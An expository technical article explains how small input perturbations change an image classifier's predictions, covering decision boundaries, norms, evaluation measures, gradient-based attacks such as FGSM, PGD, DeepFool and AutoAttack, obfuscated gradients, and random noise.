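# How Changes to an Input Image Alter the Class an Image Classifier Predicts

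## How a classifier assigns a class and how a change to its input is measured

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns each image it receives to one class from a fixed list, such as *cat*, *ship* or *goldfinch*. Since 2012, when a neural network named AlexNet won a major recognition contest, most classifiers have been neural networks: functions with millions of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets using labelled images. A trained network assigns a class to any image of the right size, even one unlike anything in its training data, so changing an image may change its predicted class. A very small change can be enough. In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2025) show a photograph of a panda that a network classifies as a wombat after the addition of barely visible noise. Other changes are easy to see but do not alter the predicted class.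 The outcome depends on the kind and size of the change, and numbers from different experiments are comparable only if the experiments use the same definitions of both.

### From pixel values to a predicted class

A digital colour image is a list of numbers, with one red, one green and one blue value for each pixel. Image files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers divide them by 255 to get a range from 0 to 1. Most of the experiments use two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images in ten classes of animals and vehicles, with 10,000 of the images set aside for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, so it has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. The usual version of ImageNet has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. These vary in size, so researchers usually resize them and cut out a square of 224 by 224 pixels,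 which has 150,528 values.

An image is therefore a point in the input space, which has one dimension per value. A perturbation δ is an arrow in that space from the image $x$ to the changed image $x + δ$. Only points whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1 are valid images.

The network is a function $f$ from this space to a list of logits, one for each class (ten for CIFAR-10, 1,000 for ImageNet). Each of its layers computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before, adds constants, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit. Networks often then convert the logits into probabilities, but this keeps their order, so it never changes the predicted class.

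Most layers in a convolutional network slide a small grid of weights, say 3 by 3, over the image. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. This operation is a convolution. The weights stay the same at every position, so a grid that responds to a vertical edge responds to it anywhere in the image. The stride is the number of pixels the grid moves between positions, and a stride of two halves the width and height of the result. Pooling also shrinks the result, by replacing each small block of values with their maximum or average. The last layers combine the remaining values into logits. Transformers, a newer type of network that cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another, also end in logits, and the definitions that follow apply to them unchanged.

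### Decision regions and boundary distance

A class's decision region is the set of points that the network assigns to that class. Two regions meet at a decision boundary, where the logits of the two classes are equal. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, describe the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ as the set of points where $f_i(x) - f_j(x) = 0$. With more than two classes, a tie between these logits affects the predicted class only where no third logit is higher.

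The boundary distance of an image is the length of the shortest perturbation that changes its predicted class $\hat{k}(x)$:

$$\min_{δ} \|δ\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{k}(x + δ) \neq \hat{k}(x).$$

A linear classifier with two classes assigns a class by the sign of the score $w^\top x + b$. Its boundary is flat, and the distance from an image $x$ to the boundary is $|w^\top x + b| / \|w\|_2$, where $\|w\|_2$ measures how fast the score can change as the image changes. An image with a large score can therefore still be close to the boundary. For example, an image with a score of 2 is 0.5 from the boundary if $\|w\|_2 = 4$, but only 0.05 from it if $\|w\|_2 = 40$.

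No such formula exists for a deep network. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that computing the exact distance is generally intractable. Published distances are therefore upper bounds, each the length of the shortest perturbation that a search found. The distance to the boundary depends heavily on direction. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows several flat slices through the input space around the same image, and the boundary is far away in slices along random directions but close in slices along selected ones.

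### Three norms

A norm condenses the thousands of separate changes in δ into one number. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L0 norm counts how many values change (some researchers count pixels instead) and is a norm only by courtesy. L2 belongs to a family with the general formula

$$\|δ\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |δ_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

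and L-infinity is what the formula approaches as $p$ grows.

Moving each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image up or down by 8/255, a limit that many experiments use, adds a faint grain to the whole picture. This perturbation has an L-infinity norm of 8/255, or about 0.03, and an L2 norm of $(8/255) \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 1.74. Turning a single black pixel white in the original image instead gives almost the same L2 norm, $\sqrt{3}$ or about 1.73, but the L-infinity norm is 1, the highest possible, and the L0 norm is 3 instead of 3,072.

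The L2 length of a change also depends on image size. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 12.2 on ImageNet, seven times the figure for CIFAR-10. An L2 length of 0.5, spread evenly, is a change of about 2.3/255 per value on CIFAR-10 but only 0.33/255 on ImageNet, less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. The scale of the values needs stating too, because many networks first subtract an average from each colour channel and divide by its standard deviation. On ImageNet, this rescaling turns a change of 8/255 into roughly 0.14. The magnitudes given here are for values between 0 and 1, before any such rescaling.

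None of the three norms measures how visible a change is. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) uses LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, to compare perturbations of 8/255 with everyday image operations. The perturbations averaged 0.067, compared with 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing, and 0.006 for saving the image as a high-quality JPEG. A person looking closely could see the perturbation in a minority of images. Norms are a poor guide to the strength of a rotation or a blur, so researchers report degrees, pixels or severity levels instead.

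### Sweeping along one direction

The basic experiment starts with an image $x$ and a direction $v$ of length 1. The experimenter records the predicted class of $x + tv$ for $t = 0$, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. If the network predicts *cat* up to $t = 0.7$ and *dog* at 0.8, a boundary lies between those two values. Binary search locates it by testing the midpoint, 0.75, keeping the half whose ends have different classes, and repeating. Ten halvings narrow the interval from 0.1 to about 0.0001. The coarse sweep must come first because a binary search between zero and some distant $t$ finds a change of class, but not necessarily the nearest one. Even the sweep can miss a decision region thinner than its step size.

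Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, ran binary searches of this kind on 100 CIFAR-10 images. For each image, they searched along 100 random directions in each of a series of subspaces built from directions where the boundary is near. They kept only boundary points that were valid images. In some subspaces, this left as few as 40% of the directions for the network with standard training, and as few as 60% for one with adversarial training, which includes deliberately perturbed images in the training data. In the discarded directions, the line left the range of valid pixel values before it reached a boundary, so an average over the kept directions tends to understate the distance.

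A line from one image to an image of another class avoids this problem. Every point on it is a valid image, and the line must cross a boundary if the network gives its two ends different classes. *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) takes small steps along such lines to find boundary points, and *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) uses binary search along them to find a starting point for a longer search. However, the direction depends on the second image, so the crossing may be much farther from the first image than the closest boundary is.

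The predicted class can change more than once along a line. Suppose the logits are 5 for *cat*, $4 + t$ for *dog* and $1 + 2t$ for *truck*. The predicted class is *cat* up to $t = 1$, *dog* from there to $t = 3$, and *truck* beyond. These logits are linear in $t$, as in a linear classifier, where a class that stops being predicted is never predicted again further along the line. In a deep network, a class can return because the logits need not be linear in $t$ and the decision regions can have almost any shape. Fawzi and colleagues draw a two-class example in which the boundary consists of two separate spheres. A line through one of the spheres starts in one class, enters the other and then returns to the first. If the experimenter clips pixel values by holding them at 0 or 1 once they reach those limits, the path itself stops being straight.

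For this reason, the share of images with a different class at exactly $t$ can fall as $t$ grows, while the share whose class has changed at least once by $t$ can only rise or stay level. Published curves may show either share.

### Four measures that are easy to confuse

Researchers report one of several percentages for a set of images. The invented predictions below show how much these percentages can differ. Perturbations A and B are within the same magnitude limit and are the only ones tried.

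| Image | True class | Prediction, no change | Prediction under A | Prediction under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| 2 | dog | dog | dog | horse |
| 3 | ship | ship | airplane | ship |
| 4 | deer | horse | deer | horse |
| 5 | truck | car | ship | car |

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate under A | predictions that differ from the prediction without change | 3 of 5 (60%) |
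| Error rate under A | predictions that differ from the true class | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Attack success rate of A | images right at first and wrong under A, among those right at first | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Robust accuracy | images right without change, under A and under B | 1 of 5 (20%) |

Accuracy alone does not show the effect of A, which changes three of the five predictions but leaves accuracy at 60%. The prediction for image 3 goes from right to wrong, for image 4 from wrong to right, and for image 5 from one wrong class to another.

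Papers name and define these measures differently. *SAIPAS* (2025), on radar images, uses "fooling rate", "attack success rate" and "error rate" as successive names for one quantity, the share of initially correctly classified images that become misclassified. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) defines attack success rate over all images, which for perturbation A would give 40% instead of 33%. Real experiments also contain images like number 4. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) had only ready-made perturbed images for some attacks, so it estimated their success rate from the drop in accuracy relative to a similar clean set. In a check over 36 models and 19 attacks, the estimate was 3.09 percentage points too low on average, because some images that were misclassified at first were classified correctly after the attack.

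Unlike the other three measures, robust accuracy covers every perturbation within the limit. This includes zero change, so an image that the network misclassifies unchanged always counts as an error. If the attack success rate also refers to the worst perturbation found, robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy times one minus the attack success rate. In the table, this gives 60% × (1 − 2/3) = 20%. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that robust accuracy and the attack success rate add up to 100% only for a network that makes no errors on unchanged images.

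No one can test every perturbation, and *RobustBlack* states that computing exact robust accuracy is in general intractable. Reported values are therefore upper bounds, and a better search lowers them. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 71.0% accuracy for an adversarially trained ResNet-101, a common convolutional network, on 1,000 unchanged ImageNet images. On the same images, with an L-infinity limit of 4/255, the network's accuracy falls to 46.5% under a 100-step search and to 42.2% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of several searches.

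Measuring accuracy at a single limit also doesn't show how quickly accuracy falls as changes get larger. In the study by Paiton and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 network with standard training has an accuracy of 95.25% on unchanged images, 51.4% at an L2 length of 0.1, 1.9% at 0.25 and zero at 0.5. The adversarially trained network starts lower, at 90.8%, but still has 65.4% at 0.5. At a length of 2 its accuracy is only 2.7%, close to the standard network's zero.

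### When the true class does not survive

Flip rate can be measured without knowing the true class. The other measures all compare the new prediction with the original image's label, which is right for the perturbed image only if both images show the same thing. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) states this assumption explicitly, though many other papers leave it implicit.

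Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, describe three ways to evaluate a prediction on a perturbed image. Here, $f(x)$ is the predicted class of an image $x$, $c(x)$ is its true class, and $x'$ is the perturbed image. A study can compare $f(x')$ with the original prediction $f(x)$, the original true class $c(x)$, or the new true class $c(x')$. Only a comparison with $c(x')$ establishes that the network has made a mistake. But perturbed images seldom have their own labels, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) observes, so experimenters use $c(x)$ instead. All three comparisons agree when the network classified the original image correctly and the perturbation doesn't change the true class.

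Large perturbations can break that condition. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) turns a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. It also replaces the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L2 norm of 19. Random noise with the same norm is imperceptible on that photograph. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) shows four changes to a photograph of a rose hip, each with an L-infinity norm of 240/255. The image still shows a rose hip after noise, motion blur or altered colour saturation, but the fourth change produces an image of another class. A network that predicted *rose hip* for every image within that limit would have perfect robust accuracy on this photograph but would misclassify the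 fourth changed image.

Papers disagree on whether 8/255 is small enough. On CIFAR-10, *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) judges that people would generally still give the original label within the limits it tested. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that perturbations within 8/255 "not infrequently" affected human perception in the same way as the model's, but gives no rate. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) tested a network that was then the most robust on CIFAR-10. Under attack at 8/255, the network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled those images, and by their answers 727 no longer clearly showed their original class. For 39% of the 727, most of the people chose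 the same wrong class as the network.

Only four people labelled the images, and three of them worked on the project. Still, the 727 images make up only 7% of the test set, which fits the judgement that people would generally keep the original label. They also account for more than a quarter of the network's errors, and leaving them out raises its robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The same correction would barely change the score of a network with standard training, which gets almost every image wrong at this limit.

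## Perturbations computed from the network's gradient

Most searches for adversarial perturbations use a gradient, which is a list with one number for each pixel value, giving the rate at which some output of the network rises as that value rises. The search adjusts the image while keeping the network's weights fixed, whereas training uses gradients to adjust the weights. Both rely on backpropagation, an algorithm that works backwards through the layers and takes only a few times as much computation as a prediction.

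### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that deep networks have adversarial perturbations too small for a person to notice. For an image $x$ and a class $l$ of their choice, they wanted the shortest perturbation that leads to $l$:

$$\min_{δ} \|δ\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{k}(x + δ) = l \quad \text{and} \quad x + δ \in [0,1]^n.$$

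This is too hard to solve exactly, so they replaced the requirement that the network predict class $l$ with a penalty, and minimised $c\,\|δ\| + L(x + δ, l)$. $L$ is the loss, the quantity that training reduces. It is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to class $l$, so a low loss means a high probability. The constant $c$ sets how much the length of the perturbation counts relative to the loss. They ran L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, with different values of $c$ to find a short perturbation that made the network predict $l$.

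The search succeeded on every image tried. AlexNet classified a set of randomly chosen photographs correctly, but classified each one as an ostrich after the change. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, less than 2/255 per pixel value. Some perturbations also worked on networks with a different structure or different training images. The classifier did not need to be deep. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in 28 by 28 grey pixels, an average distortion of 0.062 reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to zero.

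### The linear account

Early explanations blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued the opposite, that the networks are too linear. A perturbation δ shifts a linear score $w^\top x + b$ by $w^\top δ$. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the largest shift comes from moving every value by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The contributions then all add up, and the shift is

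$$ε \sum_i |w_i| = ε\,m\,n,$$

where $n$ is the number of values and $m$ the average size of a weight.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the weights all have size 0.01, moving one value by 8/255 shifts the score by about 0.0003. Moving every value in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96, which is enough to move an image with a score of 0.9 across the boundary. If the signs of the changes are random, most contributions cancel and the typical shift is about 0.017. The same weight size on an ImageNet image would give a shift of about 47, although weights need not stay the same size as images grow. Pixels that are already black or white can move in only one direction, which reduces the shift somewhat.

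A deep ReLU network is piecewise linear. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the ten logits of an MNIST network while moving an image along the worst direction according to its gradient. The curves were close to straight lines with a few bends, and the wrong class kept the highest logit over a wide range of step sizes ε. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account more strictly by computing where the linear pieces begin and end. Lines in the gradient-sign direction crossed more pieces than lines in random directions, and the original and perturbed images lay in different pieces. These results rule out a single linear piece covering the whole path, but the paper goes further and concludes that they falsify the linear account. Small contributions can still add up across many pieces if the slopes mostly keep their signs, which is all the searches below require.

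### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced with their account, applies the linear recipe to a deep network:

$$x' = x + ε\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

The search computes the loss for the true class $y$, takes its gradient with respect to the image, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by ε in that direction. This gives the worst perturbation that changes no pixel value by more than ε if the classifier is linear and has two classes. For a deep network, it gives only an estimate based on the gradient at the original image, though often a good one. At ε = 0.25, a network from 2014 misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed MNIST digits and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%.

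Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = Π\big(x^t + α\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big).$$

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the projection Π brings the image back inside the limit. For the L-infinity norm, the projection moves any value more than ε from the original back to the limit, then clips values to the range from 0 to 1. For example, if a pixel value starts at 0.500, with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, four upward steps take it to about 0.531, and further upward steps have no effect. If the sign of the gradient changes later, the value moves back down. For the L2 norm, the search steps along the gradient itself, and the projection shortens δ whenever it is longer than ε. The search usually starts from a random point within the limit, and an experimenter can run it several times per image and keep the worst result.

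Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent the usual test. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unchanged images correctly. With perturbations limited to 8/255, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step method, 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% under twenty. They also ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The end points lay far apart but had nearly the same loss, so they conjectured that no other search using only gradients would do much better. Later work showed that projected gradient descent can fail badly, but *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls it the standard benchmark for evaluating defences.

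### DeepFool and the nearest boundary

The methods with a fixed ε show whether the class changes within the limit, but not how far away the boundary is. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, estimates the boundary distance directly. It treats the network as linear around the current point, computes where the nearest boundary would then be, goes there and starts again. If $\hat{k}$ is the original predicted class and $x_i$ the current point, each round has three steps:

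1. For every other class $k$, compute the gap between the logits, $g_k = f_{\hat{k}}(x_i) - f_k(x_i)$, and the difference between their gradients, $w_k = \nabla f_k(x_i) - \nabla f_{\hat{k}}(x_i)$.
2. Estimate the distance to the boundary with class $k$ as $|g_k| / \|w_k\|_2$, and pick the class $l$ with the smallest distance.
3. Add $\dfrac{|g_l|}{\|w_l\|_2^2}\, w_l$ to the image.

The rounds continue until the predicted class changes. The steps tend to end on the boundary instead of beyond it, so at the end the algorithm lengthens the whole perturbation by 2%.

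The nearest boundary is not always the one with the class that has the second-highest logit. Suppose the logits are 5 for *cat*, 4 for *dog* and 2 for *truck*, and the gradient differences from *cat* have length 2 for *dog* and 10 for *truck*. The estimated distances are then 1/2 = 0.5 to the *dog* boundary and 3/10 = 0.3 to the *truck* boundary, so DeepFool moves the image toward *truck*.

In the 2015 experiments, DeepFool typically needed fewer than three rounds to change the predicted class. For a CIFAR-10 network, its average perturbation was 2.3% of the image's L2 length, compared with 2.4% for the search by Szegedy and colleagues and 12% for the one-step method. DeepFool took about a second per image, while the search by Szegedy and colleagues took more than 50 seconds. On ImageNet, DeepFool's average perturbation for GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, was 0.19% of the image's length.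 DeepFool chooses the step that looks best at each point and may miss a shorter route, so its averages are also upper bounds on the average length of the shortest perturbations that change the class.

### Untargeted and targeted searches

An untargeted search accepts any wrong class. DeepFool works this way, and so do the two gradient-sign formulas above, which only raise the loss of the true class. A targeted search aims at one class $l$, as in the ostrich experiment. Projected gradient descent becomes targeted if it lowers the loss of $l$ instead:

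$$x^{t+1} = Π\big(x^t - α\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, l))\big).$$

A targeted search can reach a class unrelated to the image, though it generally needs a larger perturbation. Without a target, the image tends to be assigned to a class that the network already ranked high. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, took 19,025 photographs that seven networks all classified correctly, computed perturbations on one network and tested them on the others. Among the perturbed images that another network misclassified, 71% were assigned to one of the five classes that had scored highest for the unperturbed photograph. Of the misclassified images of dogs and other canines, 84.6% were labeled as a different canine, partly because canines make up 130 of the 1,000 classes. For the 13 feline classes, the share was 51.3%. The evidence is somewhat indirect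 because the perturbations were targeted, large (up to 38/255) and computed on a different network from the one tested.

A success rate means something different for untargeted and targeted searches. In a network with dozens of dog breeds, an untargeted search can succeed by changing the prediction from German shepherd to Doberman. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) give this example in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* to explain why they tested ImageNet networks with randomly chosen target classes, which makes the attack harder.

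### How the norm limit shapes the perturbation

The norm used to limit a perturbation affects how the changes are distributed across the image. Suppose a linear score has 3,072 weights, of which twelve (the three colour values of four pixels) have size 1 and the rest have size 0.01. Under an L-infinity limit of 8/255, the worst perturbation moves every value by 8/255, because a smaller change to any value would have less effect on the score. Under an L2 limit of 0.5, the worst perturbation is proportional to the weights. The twelve important values move by about 36/255 and the others by only 0.36/255, so the change is concentrated in four pixels. Under a limit of one pixel, the search can change one of those four by any amount but must leave the rest of the image alone.

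Perturbations found for real networks cover the same range, from a faint grain over the whole picture to a few altered pixels, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) uses a separate search for each of the three norms. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) describes the most extreme case, in which only one pixel changes. The attack needs no gradient because it uses differential evolution, which starts from a few hundred random candidates, each a pixel position and a new colour. Each round combines existing candidates into new ones and keeps a new candidate if it does better, based on the network's output probabilities, than the one it would replace.

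| Images and network | Untargeted success with one pixel |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, All Convolutional Network | 22.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 31.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 35.2% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 16.0% |

The CIFAR-10 rates refer to images that the networks classified correctly at first. When the search aimed for a particular class, it succeeded only 3.6% to 6.0% of the time on the same networks. Su and colleagues also report rates of 64% to 73%, but these come from a version of CIFAR-10 with blurred, rotated and otherwise damaged images, and include images that the networks had already misclassified. On that version, allowing three pixels instead of one raised the rate for the All Convolutional Network from 69% to 87%. The ImageNet figure comes from 150 images.

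The new colour is usually far from the old one, by an average of 123 to 145 steps out of 255 per channel for the three CIFAR-10 networks. Spreading the change over more pixels makes it fainter. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) changes five pixels by an average of 19 steps per channel and succeeds on 61% to 78% of CIFAR-10 images, depending on the network.

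Su and colleagues point out that tiny changes adding up over thousands of values can't alone explain their result. For the images that one pixel can flip, the network must respond strongly to that pixel's three color values. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) notes that a network vulnerable to ordinary perturbations may withstand one-pixel changes, and vice versa, so the two weaknesses may be separate.

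### How accuracy falls as the limit rises

A correctly classified image stays correctly classified under every perturbation of size up to ε only if its distance to the decision boundary is greater than ε, so a curve of robust accuracy against ε shows how these distances vary across images. Paiton and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network with standard training. Nearly half of the images it classified correctly were within an L2 distance of 0.1 of a boundary, and almost all the others were within 0.25.

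For the L-infinity norm, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found average distances of 0.8% and 1.5% of the brightest pixel value on two CIFAR-10 networks from 2015. If an image's brightest value is the maximum possible, these distances are about 2/255 and 4/255. The usual limit of 8/255 is two to four times as large, which explains why networks with standard training classify almost no images correctly at that limit.

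Classifiers tolerate larger changes to simple grey images, but their accuracy still falls to zero. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST. The network correctly classified 91.61% of the 10,000 test images when they were unchanged, but none under projected gradient descent at ε = 0.1 or 0.2.

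The one-step method gives a less reliable curve. In the study by Mądry and colleagues, it reduced the accuracy of an MNIST network with standard training from 99.2% to 6.4% at ε = 0.3. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets it failed to change the predicted class of a few images, however large they made ε. A single long step can cross another class's region and end in a region of the original class.

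### Gradients that carry no signal

A gradient-based search can fail because no decision boundary is nearby or because the gradient doesn't point toward one. Suppose a program rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels before passing the image to an ordinary network. A tiny change to a pixel value almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient with respect to the original image is zero. Projected gradient descent then stays at its starting point, and the measured robust accuracy is high, although the network is no less sensitive than before to changes that cross a rounding threshold.

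Athalye and colleagues call such cases obfuscated gradients and describe three causes. Operations like rounding make the gradient zero, undefined or wrong. Random operations, such as resizing each image by a random amount, give a different gradient on each run. Very long computations can make the gradient shrink toward zero or grow without bound.

Each of these problems has a remedy. For rounding, the search uses the rounded image to compute the prediction but ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient, which is inexact but good enough over many steps. For random operations, the search averages the gradient over many random draws. For long computations, it rewrites the problem in terms of a different variable with usable gradients. Athalye and colleagues tried these remedies on nine defences from a major machine learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The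 searches broke six of those completely and one partly, and four of the seven had no accuracy left when tested without additional adversarial training.

The scale of the logits can also hide the gradient. The cross-entropy loss has the gradient

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the logit and $p_i$ the probability of class $i$. With two classes and logits of 5 and 3, the true class has a probability of 0.88 and the gradient is useful. Multiply all logits by 100, and every prediction and every boundary stays the same. But the probability of the other class is now about $10^{-87}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and both terms vanish. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 network with this problem. Almost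 all entries of its gradient were exactly zero, and projected gradient descent was useless until they divided the logits by a constant.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs, each of them something that should not happen if the search works properly:

- The one-step method beats a search with many steps.
- A search without access to the gradient beats one that has it.
- Random sampling within the limit finds changes of class where the gradient search finds none.
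- A larger limit doesn't increase the success rate.
- Accuracy stays above zero even when there is no limit at all.

Mądry and colleagues point out that a search allowed to change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The network gives that grey image one class, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy cannot exceed 10%. If the measured accuracy is higher, the search has failed.

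However, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat passing all five tests as sufficient evidence that a defence does not obfuscate gradients. They studied defences that add random noise inside the network and conclude that the tests do not catch every case.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four searches for perturbations that make a network misclassify an image. It needs no tuning for each new network, and an image counts as correctly classified only if all four searches fail.

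Two of the searches are versions of projected gradient descent that choose their own step size. They start with steps of 2ε and check their progress at set intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, they halve the step and continue from the best point so far. One version uses the cross-entropy. The other uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits:

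$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies the top and the bottom alike, so the loss stays the same. AutoAttack runs a targeted form of this loss against nine classes in turn. The third search, FAB, looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the class, much as DeepFool does. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the network's outputs, so a useless gradient cannot stop it.

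Across 43 adversarially trained networks, robust accuracy averaged 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of projected gradient descent with cross-entropy, and 48.53% with the automatic step size and the new loss. Croce and Hein then ran the full set of attacks, AutoAttack, on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 networks it was lower by more than 10%. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, and researchers can add searches designed for that defence.

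### The path of the search

Projected gradient descent also produces an intermediate image at every step, and some researchers use these images to judge a network's robustness. To test this approach, Durgule compared the Fashion-MNIST network with standard training to two adversarially trained ones.

| Training | Unchanged images | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
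| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule recorded 20 steps of the search at ε = 0.1 for 3,000 correctly classified images per network. The standard network's loss rose quickly, and most of its errors appeared after the first step. The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, ending at averages of 0.388 and 0.440, although their accuracies at ε = 0.2 differ by 60 percentage points. At the start of the search, successive gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 in the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.20 in the more robust network (1 means the same direction). Durgule concludes that neither the loss nor the alignment of gradients indicates how robust a network is, and that the number of steps before the first error distinguishes the networks better.

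The result for gradient direction is the most convincing, because a steady gradient was associated with less robustness. The argument from the loss curves is weaker, because Durgule recorded them at ε = 0.1, where the two networks have almost the same robust accuracy and similar curves are expected. The case for counting steps is limited for the same reason. At that ε, about 85% of correctly classified images survive the full search in one network and 89% in the other, which leaves little difference to measure. Comparing all three measures at ε = 0.2, where the networks do differ, would be a fairer test. The study also covers only one small architecture and one dataset, and did not use AutoAttack.

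## Random noise

Random noise usually has to be much larger than an adversarial perturbation to change the predicted class. In the earlier linear example with 3,072 weights, moving every value by 8/255 shifts the score by 0.96 if the signs are chosen to have the most effect, but typically by only about 0.017 if they are random. The two perturbations have the same L2 length and differ only in direction. An image with a score of 0.9 would typically cross the boundary only if random-sign noise moved every value by about 1.6, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

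### One random direction

The ratio of the two shifts is about 55, the square root of 3,072. Fawzi and colleagues proved that this square root holds for flat boundaries in general. Suppose the boundary is at distance $r$ from the image, and let $u$ be the direction of length 1 that points straight at it. Moving a distance $t$ along another direction $v$ of length 1 brings the image closer to the boundary by $t\,u^\top v$, so the image reaches the boundary at

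$$|t| = \frac{r}{|u^\top v|}.$$

The squares of the $d$ coordinates of $v$ add up to 1. If $v$ is random, these squares all have the same average, so each averages $1/d$. Since $u^\top v$ is the coordinate of $v$ along $u$, its typical size is $1/\sqrt{d}$. The distance to the boundary along $v$ is therefore about $\sqrt{d}\,r$, which is about $55r$ for CIFAR-10 and $388r$ for ImageNet.

The distance varies a lot between directions. It is more than $1.5\sqrt{d}\,r$ for half of them, and more than $10\sqrt{d}\,r$ for about one in twelve, because $u^\top v$ is close to zero. Many of these distances would put pixel values far outside the valid range.

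A search with a little freedom does much better. Suppose it can use any combination of $m$ random directions, which together span an $m$-dimensional subspace. The best direction is then the part of $u$ that lies in the subspace. The squared length of that part is a sum of $m$ squared coordinates, so it averages $m/d$, and the distance to the boundary is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;r.$$

The smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class has norm $\sqrt{d}\,r$ when the search is restricted to one random direction and $r$ when it can use all $d$ input dimensions, where $r$ is the image's distance to the decision boundary. If the number of random directions $m$ is 1% of $d$, the norm is only $10r$. On ImageNet, where $d$ is 150,528, a search restricted to about 1,500 random directions can therefore still find small perturbations.

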